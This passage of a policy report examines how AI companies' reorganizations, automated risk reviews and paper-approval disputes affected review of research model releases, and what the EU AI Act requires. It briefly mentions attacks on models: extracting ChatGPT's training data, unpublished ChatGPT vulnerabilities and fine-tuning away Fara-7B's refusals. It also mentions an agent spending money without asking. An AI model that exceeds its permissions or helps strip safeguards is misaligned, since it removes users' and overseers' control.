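Galactica came out two months later, and LLaMA three months after that. There is no public sign that either of the old teams was due to review Galactica's demo, so it isn't clear that they would have caught its problems. Ross Taylor's explanation, that Galactica's makers were overstretched, doesn't depend on the reorganization. The timing is also weak evidence, because Meta reorganizes so often that almost any release comes soon after some change.

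Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023. TechTarget, a technology news site, said this seemed counterproductive given how much influence Meta had over open-source AI through its Llama models. The team's members may have kept assessing models from other positions in the company. It isn't clear whether they had been reviewing FAIR's work or, if so, who took over the reviews.

FAIR had an unsettled 2025. Its leader, Joelle Pineau, announced her resignation in April, days before Meta released Llama 4 to complaints that the launch was rushed, according to Fortune (2025). Only timing links the two events, and FAIR didn't build Llama 4. In May, FAIR's multimedia team moved to a new unit called AGI Foundations while the rest of FAIR stayed separate, as Axios reported in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Multimedia research can include models that imitate voices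 and faces, so Meta should have checked who would review that team's uploads after the move, and it may have done so without announcing it.

Meta made FAIR part of its new Superintelligence Labs at the end of June. In October, it cut roughly 600 of the division's several thousand jobs, including some at FAIR, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). Chief AI officer Alexandr Wang told staff in a memo that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". The memo was about bureaucracy in general, and there is no evidence that he meant safety review. Having fewer conversations may well speed up research, but teams still need to consult a reviewer before a risky release.

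The changes continued in 2026, when Meta laid off 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce (Logothetis, *Meta lays off 8,000 as it bets on AI*), and moved 7,000 employees to AI teams (Chandler, *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams*, 2026). The number of reviewers among them isn't public. If one in twenty of those who moved joined a group that publishes models, about 350 people would have been learning its release rules at the same time. In June, Meta also appointed Dawn Song as vice president of AI research (Hale, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, 2026).

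### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta also changed how it reviews products. Previously, human risk assessors had to approve an update before a product team could send it to billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) uses internal documents to describe the new system, which Meta expected to handle up to 90% of risk assessments. The team fills in a questionnaire, and in most cases an AI system returns an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. A person may review a project if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, but the team decides whether to ask.

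The company still learns from the form that a launch is coming, so it may get as much notice as before. The power to stop a launch changes more, because a team that disagrees with a requirement also confirms its own compliance. The Information reported in February 2025 that Meta's privacy teams might lose authority to delay launches, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*.

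Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, which it would audit, and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises. He pointed out that Meta doesn't mainly judge product managers and engineers on privacy. Allyn and Bond add that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products.

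Audits help, but they are better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If Meta handled 20,000 reviews a year, automated 90% of them and audited a random 2% of the automated decisions, its auditors would look at 360 cases. A research group that submitted 50 projects, all of which the software decided, could expect one to be audited.

In October 2025, the same week as the cuts in Wang's division, Meta cut staff in its risk organization. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports more than 100 cuts. Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told employees that Meta needed fewer people because it was replacing one-off manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process. The jobs cut included program managers for product risk, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.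 Neither account connects the cuts to FAIR's releases.

By March 2026, Meta was turning its product privacy review into a cross-company "Risk Review" that also covers safety and security (Protti, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, 2026). Its software fills in forms, points out relevant requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases, the software makes a first pass and experts check that pass for accuracy. Protti doesn't say whether they check every result or only a sample, and he describes manual work as "the fallback — not the default".

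Both sources concern products and features. The 2025 documents describe changes to Meta's apps, and Protti's examples are phones, computers and wearable devices. Neither source mentions FAIR's uploads, which might go through the same system if Meta counts them as launches.

If research releases do go through review, software that scans code as people write it could detect unregistered projects, provided researchers keep their code where the software can access it. Automation could also give experts more time for unusual cases, and a new kind of research model is much more likely to be unusual than a change to a button on Instagram.

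But someone first has to recognize the case as unusual. The makers of a voice model could truthfully answer that it collects no user data, has no customers and won't appear in any app. On a questionnaire designed for apps, those answers would suggest low risk. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues that assessing risk requires understanding who will use a product, in what context, and whom it will affect. That is especially hard to put on a form when anyone can download the model.

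### Google's three changes

Google first did the opposite of Meta. In February 2021, it put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, as Grant and Bass reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (2021). It later divided the work again.

The 2023 merger that created Google DeepMind took the Brain team out of Google Research. Google's 2026 report describes the Launch Review forum that approves Google DeepMind's models, but it doesn't make clear whether the forum also reviews Google Research's models. Two people who worked together in Google Research in 2022 might therefore have different reviewers now if only one of them moved to Google DeepMind. There is no public record of who reviewed Brain's releases before the merger, so outsiders can't tell whether it made review stricter or weaker.

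In early 2024, Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN. The team had reviewed new AI products against the company's AI principles, according to the Wired story *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. BTW Media adds that RESIN had about 30 people, did more than 500 reviews in 2023 and covered all of Google's core services. Its leader, Jen Gennai, and its lead ethics specialist, Sara Tangdall, left in January 2024. About 90% of the staff moved to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services, and the rest stayed in RESIN.

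Google's reorganization left about three people on the review team. To keep up the previous year's pace, each would have had to finish more than three reviews a week, compared with about one every three weeks before the reorganization, so most of the reviews must have moved elsewhere or stopped. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said the change would strengthen and expand the work, but he declined to explain who would do it. Sumability's *Google Restructures AI Ethics Team, Future Uncertain* reports that some employees hadn't been told either.

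Google had hundreds of other people working on AI oversight, so the reviews may have continued without much interruption. Laurie Richardson, the vice president for trust and safety, wrote the foreword to Google's 2026 report on responsible AI, which suggests that her department did take on a larger role. RESIN worked mainly on products, though, and it is unclear whether it ever reviewed models that Google's researchers published.

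The third change came in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, as Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Kavukcuoglu now oversees frontier research, the development of the Gemini models and the Gemini app. If the Launch Review forum is still part of Google DeepMind, the same executive is responsible for the researchers, the product and the body that approves their models. The announcement doesn't mention review. Google made the change after model delays and several prominent departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), so the new leadership had a reason to hurry.

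Later that month, Google told staff that it was moving Google DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Staff told their managers that they would have less independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a concern that the team would be worse at identifying cybersecurity threats in new models.

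The move might make the testers more independent of the laboratory, because its managers would no longer decide the testers' budgets and promotions. But the testers would now work for the people who defend the company's reputation to governments, and a report that a Google model could help someone build a weapon would make that job harder. Hearing about models late could do more damage than this conflict of interest, because the testers would have to test them in a hurry or after release.

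These are predictions by people who opposed the move. The press accounts seem to rely on the same Wall Street Journal article, and they don't identify a release that was tested less rigorously. Google could keep the testers well informed by giving them the same access to unreleased models as before.

### Microsoft's reviewers are attached to divisions

Microsoft's central program is designed to survive reorganizations. The vice presidents on its Responsible AI Council represent all areas of the business. If a laboratory moves, the Office of Responsible AI remains and the company's rules still apply.

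A reorganization is more likely to change a team's local reviewers than its central ones. Microsoft describes its champions, the employees who help colleagues follow the rules, as "embedded across product groups". A lab that joins a product group might therefore get more help than it had in Microsoft Research, though research divisions may have champions too.

The laboratory AI Frontiers, which lists the Fara1.5 paper among its publications, stopped being part of Microsoft Research in September 2026, less than three months after the release of the Fara1.5 weights. If a user now found a way to make the model skip its critical points and spend money without asking, it isn't clear which division would train a corrected version or which would review it. The move can't explain the gaps in the model's published test results, because the release came before the move.

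Since March 2026, Microsoft's security chief, Igor Tsyganskiy, has also run Microsoft Research. This could help review, because a security chief is used to thinking about what an attacker would do with a release. It could also create a conflict, because he is responsible both for publishing research and for limiting the risks of doing so. Nothing public shows how the change has affected review.

The table covers what is known about reviewers in each case. No research release clearly went wrong because of these reorganizations.

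| Reorganization | Who reviewed research releases before | Who did afterwards | What the company explained publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta splits up its AI division, 2022 | Unclear; FAIR and Responsible AI shared a division | Unclear | Its reasons, which concerned products |
| Meta breaks up Responsible AI, 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing known about research review |
| Meta automates risk reviews, from 2025 | Unclear; human assessors approved products | Unclear; for products, software makes a first pass | The new process for products |
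| Meta cuts FAIR and risk staff, October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing known about research review |
| Google merges Brain and DeepMind, 2023 | Unclear | By 2026, the Launch Review forum for Google DeepMind | The forum, in its 2026 report |
| Google splits up RESIN, 2024 | Unclear; RESIN reviewed products | Unclear | That the work would continue, without details |
| Google moves the responsibility team, 2026 | The Launch Review forum, with the team testing models | Probably the same, with the testers outside the laboratory | Nothing known about research review |
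| AI Frontiers leaves Microsoft Research, 2026 | Reviewers chosen by its division, under the company's Standard | Unclear | Nothing known about research review |

### Does it help to put reviewers closer to the work?

Companies often defend these changes by arguing that reviewers do more good when they work closely with the people building the technology. Michael Bennett, who leads responsible AI work at Northeastern University, told TechTarget there was some logic in moving Meta's ethics staff closer to its engineers. Google made a related argument about RESIN, saying the change would put responsible innovation at the center of its trust and safety work.

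A reviewer who attends a team's weekly meetings knows about a model months before its release. She can suggest leaving out the voice encoder when that takes an afternoon, before the researchers have built the paper around it. She also understands the model well enough to choose a sensible test. A central reviewer who first learns of the project from a form has none of these advantages.

A reviewer who works inside a research laboratory may find it harder to refuse a release. If the laboratory's director decides on her promotion and wants a paper out quickly, objecting could hurt her chances. A company can avoid this by letting her advise the team while someone in another division makes the final decision. Meta describes its entire company as the "first line of defence" on privacy, following the guidance of its compliance experts. That makes sense if the experts can still overrule a team,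 but much less if cuts and automation leave them too few people to review its work.

The argument for moving reviewers closer to research also depends on some of them moving there. Google sent most of RESIN to a department that deals with abuse of its services, and two years later it moved Google DeepMind's testers out of the laboratory. Some of those testers had asked to join research groups, according to Shopifreaks.

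## Does review of research papers serve safety or the company?

It is often unclear who reviews the models that research groups release, but Google requires its researchers to get internal approval before they submit a paper to a conference or journal. Meta reportedly added an extra review in 2025. In the disputes that became public, Google mostly seemed to be protecting its reputation, its legal position or its lead over competitors. Only one known dispute, over security flaws in ChatGPT, involved a clear safety reason for delay, and even that reason wouldn't normally justify blocking a paper permanently.

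### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

Google's standard review of research papers looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In 2020, apparently in June, the company added another round for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation. The list of sensitive topics had dozens of entries, including bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, COVID-19, insurance, religion, location data and systems that recommend content.

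Some of these subjects involve risks to the public. A face-analysis model could help a government identify protesters, and a location dataset could reveal where people live. But the list sorted research by subject, regardless of what a release would let people do. So a survey article about the oil industry would get extra scrutiny, while a model that imitates voices might not, unless voices were among the topics Reuters didn't name.

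In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. For a paper on recommendation systems like YouTube's, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they needn't hide from the real challenges. The draft had warned of disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version says these systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and doesn't mention any Google product. In another paper, the researchers softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

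The review of a third paper shows how legal and safety concerns can differ. Researchers found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers, the authors removed passages about how this might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The cuts may have reduced Google's legal risk, but they did not protect the people whose data a model could reveal. A safety reviewer would have asked whether the paper printed anyone's phone number, and whether readers could use the method on models already in use. Someone at Google may have asked these questions, since Insurance Journal describes only a small part of the exchange.

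*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, complained internally about lawyers' changes to what was probably the same paper. He wrote that the changes played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's technology, and he compared the intervention to "Big Brother stepping in".

### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

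The best-known dispute concerned "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper critical of large language models. In September 2020, Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, approached Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they wrote the paper with five others. It surveyed known problems, such as the energy that training consumes and the difficulty of finding biases in enormous collections of web text, and reported no new experiments. Google already used a large language model, BERT, in its search engine.

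The team submitted the paper for internal review on October 7, and Google approved it the next day, according to Vice. In late November, an executive named Megan Kacholia told Gebru she had about a week to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

Gebru described what happened in an email to colleagues, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In two months, the policy staff had sent her no feedback, only requests for updates. Managers wouldn't tell her who had objected. Her own manager could only read the criticisms aloud to her from a "privileged and confidential" document.

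According to Gebru's notes, the document contained no requests for specific edits. It included complaints that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and a statement that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Gebru replied with six pages of explanation and asked how she could revise the paper.

Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, gave the company's side in an email that Platformer also published. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that someone had approved it without waiting for the reviewers. A team from several departments then decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". Dean said, for example, that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and reducing their biases.

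Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and made the process more transparent. She said she would otherwise leave later. Google rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately. She says the company fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation.

Dean had a point about notice, because one day is too short for a serious review. But according to a letter from Google employees that Vice describes, most internal reviews happened right before the deadline, and 41% happened after it. If those figures are right, Google rarely enforced the two-week rule, so the late submission probably wasn't the main reason it ordered the retraction.

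The quality complaint is also a weak reason to retract the paper. Authors can usually fix missing citations in an afternoon, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in 2021. Google could reasonably decline to put its name on an article it considered unfair, and Bender could still have published it without the Google employees' names. But readers would then not have known that Google's own ethics researchers had helped write it.

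Google's stated objections did not include any claim that the paper was dangerous. Reuters couldn't determine whether the paper went through the sensitive-topics round, but both sides agree that people from other parts of the company reviewed it. Google's process therefore had a broad scope and could stop publication even after approval, but it had no test for harm to anyone outside Google.

Google tightened the process afterwards. A company source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from legal experts, product teams and others with relevant expertise. Product teams may know a technology's weaknesses best, but they also have the most to lose from a critical paper.

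### Google DeepMind's publication rules in 2025

By 2025, Google was more openly concerned about competitors. In April the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish work on AI. The company vetted papers more strictly and held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

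Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini model look worse than others. A current researcher said they couldn't imagine Google publishing its 2017 "transformers" paper now. That paper introduced the design behind most large language models, including those of Google's rivals.

A fixed six-month delay makes commercial sense in a field that changes this quickly, but less sense as a safety measure, because a technique that helps someone build a weapon would be just as dangerous after six months. The delay would improve safety only if Google used the time to prepare a defence or warn the people affected.

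According to Berkowitz's (2025) summary of the Financial Times article in *Shifting Tides*, Google DeepMind also blocked particular papers. One compared Gemini unfavorably with OpenAI's GPT-4. Another revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT rather than in Google's own products, and the laboratory may have blocked it to avoid seeming too combative.

The laboratory replied that its rules make clear early on what researchers can publish, which prevents wasted effort. It said it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. It also said it follows responsible disclosure for security flaws, giving the developer time to fix a problem before making it public.

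Responsible disclosure is a good reason to delay a paper, and researchers at Google DeepMind had delayed one for that reason before. In 2023 a team led by the laboratory found a way to extract ChatGPT's training data. The researchers told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later, according to SC Media's *What can you get for $200?*. The same policy could explain a delay to the later ChatGPT paper. It would explain a permanent block only if OpenAI couldn't fix the flaw and publication would have put many users at risk, and it isn't clear whether both were true.

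Another part of Google has argued for more openness about such flaws. Google Cloud describes how its security researchers found vulnerabilities in Google's own AI platform, discovered similar ones at another large cloud provider and reported them. It calls on the industry to normalize discussion of vulnerability research.

Carlini eventually left Google DeepMind and explained publicly that he no longer believed its leadership supported his kind of security and privacy research. He said he had managed to write his papers only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". This is one person's account, and he praised his immediate managers. But if researchers come to see review as a commercial obstacle, some will get used to working around it and may treat a required safety test the same way.

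### Meta's extra review, and developments in 2026

In autumn 2025, two people told The Information that Meta now required an additional review of FAIR's research before publication. Six people said some of the group's members saw this as a new restriction on their freedom. The Information linked the change to Meta's wish for FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

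Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, reportedly told colleagues in September that perhaps he should quit as its chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* adds that he was also reacting to Shengjia Zhao's appointment as chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence labs. In November he told employees that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The publication rule was therefore probably one of several reasons for his decision to leave.

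It isn't public who carries out FAIR's extra review or what they look for. They might check safety too. Even if they don't, Meta's safety reviewers could learn through the process that a team is about to release a model, because researchers usually post the weights at about the same time as the paper. But the paper reviewers would have to ask about weights and pass the answer on.

Neither company appears to have announced a change to these publication rules in 2026. In January, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported that AI companies were withholding research they might once have shared.

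In a newer dispute at Google DeepMind, London staff objected in November 2026 to agreements that forbid them to disparage the company, according to a Washington Post report relayed in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has already changed new hires' contracts, according to *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026). These agreements don't control papers, but they could discourage employees from speaking publicly if a reviewer ignored a warning about a dangerous release.

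### The case for research autonomy

Research is more informative when a company can't choose which findings to publish. Suppose its researchers complete ten studies of a product, five favorable and five unfavorable, and managers block four of the unfavorable ones. Readers then see six studies, five of them favorable, and get the wrong overall impression even if every published result is accurate.

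Researchers who are free to publish can also find faults in their own employer's products. In 2018, while Gebru worked at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published *Gender Shades*, a study of services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Microsoft's and IBM's services were nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women. Gebru had given her bosses little warning that the study included Microsoft. According to Simonite, she faced nothing more than questions from a product manager. Her laboratory promoted press coverage of the study on its homepage, and both companies issued contrite statements. Under Google's 2020 policy, a similar study of Google's own services would have required consulting public relations staff first.

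A thorough review of every paper would also be slow, and most of the papers would pose little danger. Google's researchers had more than 1,000 projects in the year before December 2020. If each produced one paper, reviewers would have received about 20 a week on average, and many more before a large conference. Dean acknowledged that too many checks could become cumbersome.

The evidence on recruitment is less clear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the laboratory hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki Data, which calculated these figures, said the decline coincided with tighter publication rules. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* also reports that some researchers left because of the rules. But staff told Nolan about higher pay elsewhere,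 low morale and the appeal of shares in rival companies, any of which could have had a larger effect.

Outsiders also lose something when a laboratory publishes less. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, doubted that Google DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). She may be too pessimistic about that example, because the reported six-month delay applies to strategic generative AI research, which might not include a protein model.

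### The case for central control

The strongest argument for central control is that a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so wrongly approving a harmful model can do far more harm than delaying a harmless one. The same can apply to a paper that explains a dangerous method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

Researchers are also poor judges of their own work, even when they are honest, because they have spent months on it and want it to succeed. Conference reviewers provide an outside opinion on a paper's quality, but they may not consider how someone could misuse the model. Their reviews also come too late if the team posts the weights before the conference decides.

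The company also has a legal reason to review papers. It may have to pay if a release breaks the law, and most computer scientists aren't qualified to decide whether a practice violates European privacy law. It is reasonable for a lawyer to correct a false legal claim or ask an author to leave legal conclusions to someone else, but much less reasonable to play down an accurate finding because it might cost the company money.

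A company that pays for research may also want a head start on using it. A six-month delay for that purpose is acceptable, as long as the company doesn't present it as a safety measure.

The cases for autonomy and control conflict less than they seem to, because most of the arguments for autonomy are about findings, while the strongest arguments for control are about things that people can download and run. A company could let researchers report everything they learned about a voice model, including how badly it failed, and still withhold its weights. The difficult exceptions are papers that are themselves dangerous, such as one that contains a working recipe for a toxin.

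### Can a company separate the two kinds of review?

One way to tell a safety objection from a commercial one is to imagine that a university had written the paper about some other company's product. If the objection still makes sense, it may be about safety.

| Paper | What Google reportedly did | Would a safety objection remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | Asked for a positive tone | No |
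| Mistakes by Google Translate | Asked for softer wording | No |
| Personal data in language models | Had the legal risks removed | Perhaps, over exposed data or the attack method, but the legal cuts didn't address either |
| "Stochastic Parrots" | Ordered authors to retract it or remove their names | No |
| Gemini compared with GPT-4 | Blocked it | No |
| Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT | Blocked it | Yes, for a delay while OpenAI fixed them |

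The table includes only disputes that employees or journalists made public. People are more likely to complain about a commercial objection than a sensible safety one, so Google may have stopped dangerous papers without anyone complaining.

Separate reviewers would help with the easy cases. One group could judge only what people might do with a release, while another handled trade secrets, law and publicity. A publicity officer could then object to a paper's tone without claiming that it was unsafe. But some findings concern both groups. A cheaper way to train powerful models is a valuable secret, and it might also help criminals build such a model. If both groups report to an executive who wants to keep the method private, the safety reviewers will face little resistance when they recommend secrecy, even if their reasons are weak.

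Written reasons for rejecting a paper would make it easier to detect when review serves the company instead of safety. Google said that managers hadn't been more open with Gebru because they feared she would spread their feedback inside the company. But scientific journals routinely send authors written criticism without naming the reviewers, so Google could have protected its reviewers and still given her the text. An author who is told that "section three omits newer work on energy use" can add that work. If the written reason is that the paper is too bleak, anyone who reads the file later can see that the rejection had nothing to do with safety.

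A company could also tell readers when it has made cuts. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, OpenAI says it usually removes secret details from outside evaluators' reports but lets the evaluators say when the cuts were large. A similar note on a research paper would protect the secret while letting readers know that something was removed. In 2021, editors of a new journal on AI ethics proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. But companies may resist. Two people told Reuters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish until at least October 5, 2026.

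Deadlines need to work differently for the two kinds of review. If the publicity staff don't answer within two weeks, the paper can go ahead, because the worst likely result is some embarrassment. But a model's weights have to stay private until the safety reviewers answer, since silence may only mean that nobody has looked. Researchers then need a guaranteed date for an answer, and a senior person to contact if reviewers miss it, so that a reviewer can't block a release indefinitely by doing nothing.

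Researchers also need to be able to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the refusal. In Gebru's case, Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision, and Dean was the head of research, so no one in the division ranked above him. An appeal to someone outside the division might have settled the dispute with a few added citations. If the appeal were about releasing a model, the weights would have to stay private until it was over.

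## Does the law require review of research releases?

The law doesn't require review of most research releases. The EU's AI Act requires broad safety testing only for the most powerful general-purpose models and, from December 2027, for systems with certain high-risk uses. California's and New York's frontier-model laws apply only to models far larger than a typical research model, and they mainly require companies to publish a safety policy and follow it. The most important recent change is a narrower EU rule that, since December 2, 2026, has banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban gives anyone releasing an image generator a strong reason to test it first.

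A law may require a company to disclose its tests without requiring it to run any. If a law requires a company to follow its own policy, the company has to do only what that policy says.

### Does the EU's research exclusion cover public weights?

The AI Act applies to organizations inside and outside the EU that place AI on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. The Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service.

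The Article 2(8) exclusion ends when the model is placed on the market. Under the definitions in the Act's first chapter (reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*), a company does this when it first supplies the model in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. An upload to Hugging Face that Europeans can download counts as this if the activity is commercial. A university laboratory could plausibly argue that its uploads aren't commercial. That argument is weaker for Microsoft, because it offered Fara1.5 on its own developer platform as a tool for companies building agents.

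Article 2(6) is harder to interpret. A research team could say that it built the model only to study a scientific question and that publishing weights is how scientists share results. But research must be the "sole" purpose, and a team that releases weights under the MIT licence allows any company to use them commercially. Apollo Research, a safety organization that analyzed the exclusion for models used inside companies, also considers it narrow. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, support a narrow reading too. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development*, developers still have to comply once a system that the Act covers goes on the market.

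Weights released publicly under an open licence therefore probably don't qualify for either exclusion. Meta's original release of LLaMA would have been more likely to qualify under Article 2(6), because Meta approved each researcher and allowed only noncommercial research. VibeVoice falls between the two, because its model card limited it to research but its licence didn't. The Act doesn't address such a case, and a court might rely more on the model card than on the licence.

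### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

If the Act does apply, most of its duties for models depend on whether a model is "general-purpose", meaning it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give a rough numerical test for this. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model generally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

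A research group can easily exceed that threshold. With the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches it after about 2.4 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines' reference models have only 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train.

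The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation, including its testing process and evaluation results, and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. None of these duties directly requires a safety test, and the Act doesn't specify which evaluations an ordinary model needs.

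Open-source models have a partial exemption. If the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the weights and basic technical information are public, the provider doesn't have to keep the technical documentation or prepare the information for other companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary. People who have the weights can examine the model themselves, which partly justifies the exemption, but they can't work out from the weights which tests the developer ran. The exemption removes the only ordinary duty that would have required the provider to keep a record of test results.

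A research-only licence wouldn't qualify for this exemption, because it restricts use. A laboratory that chose one to support its claim to be doing pure research could therefore face more paperwork if the claim failed.

The rules are much stricter for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models that meet other criteria. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Open-source models are not exempt. Most research models are far too small to trigger these duties.

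These duties probably don't apply to the hypothetical voice model. According to PYMNTS, the guidelines treat a model trained only to generate speech from text as too specialized to be general-purpose, even if its training used ten times the usual threshold of compute.

### How much fine-tuning makes a team responsible?

Research groups often start from another company's model, as the Fara-7B and WizardLM-2 teams did. Under the Commission's guidelines, a team that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if it changes the model significantly. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the team can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk.

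For a model with 7 billion parameters and no known training figure, the lower cutoff works out as:

(10²³ ÷ 3) ÷ (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.9 × 10¹¹ tokens

That is about 800 billion tokens of further training. Fara-7B's training set had 1.8 million examples. To reach the cutoff in one pass, those examples would have to average about 440,000 tokens each, the length of several novels. Research fine-tuning typically uses far fewer tokens than the cutoff, so the team usually takes on no duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

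A numerical cutoff for computation is easy to check and spares thousands of hobbyists and small laboratories from filing documents about minor changes. But computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risks. If training on a few thousand examples were enough to remove Fara-7B's refusals, a team could publish the modified model without counting as its provider.

### What changed in Europe in 2026

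The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but left the research exclusions and the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. Providers that put a general-purpose model on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to the European Commission (2025).

The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which require testing and a compliance assessment before a system goes on the market. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as identifying people remotely from their bodies or behavior, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A model that recognizes people by how they walk could fall into the first group, even if it were open source. But the category depends largely on what the provider intends the system to do, and a laboratory might describe its model as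 a study of human movement. The rules would generally cover a system that went on the market before the deadline only if its design later changed significantly.

Another rule requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until December 2 to comply. Open-source systems aren't exempt, so the rule could apply to a voice model that isn't covered by the general-purpose duties. A watermark that users can delete may not be robust enough, although the Act requires only what is technically feasible. The rule covers "systems", so a laboratory could also argue that model weights alone don't count as a system. That argument would be weaker if the laboratory had also posted a script that runs the model.

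The new ban on sexual material also took effect on December 2. It covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider breaks the law by releasing a system meant to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification".

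The ban doesn't prescribe a test, but a provider can hardly know what its system reproducibly generates without trying it. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. A team would struggle to demonstrate this without testing its safeguards.

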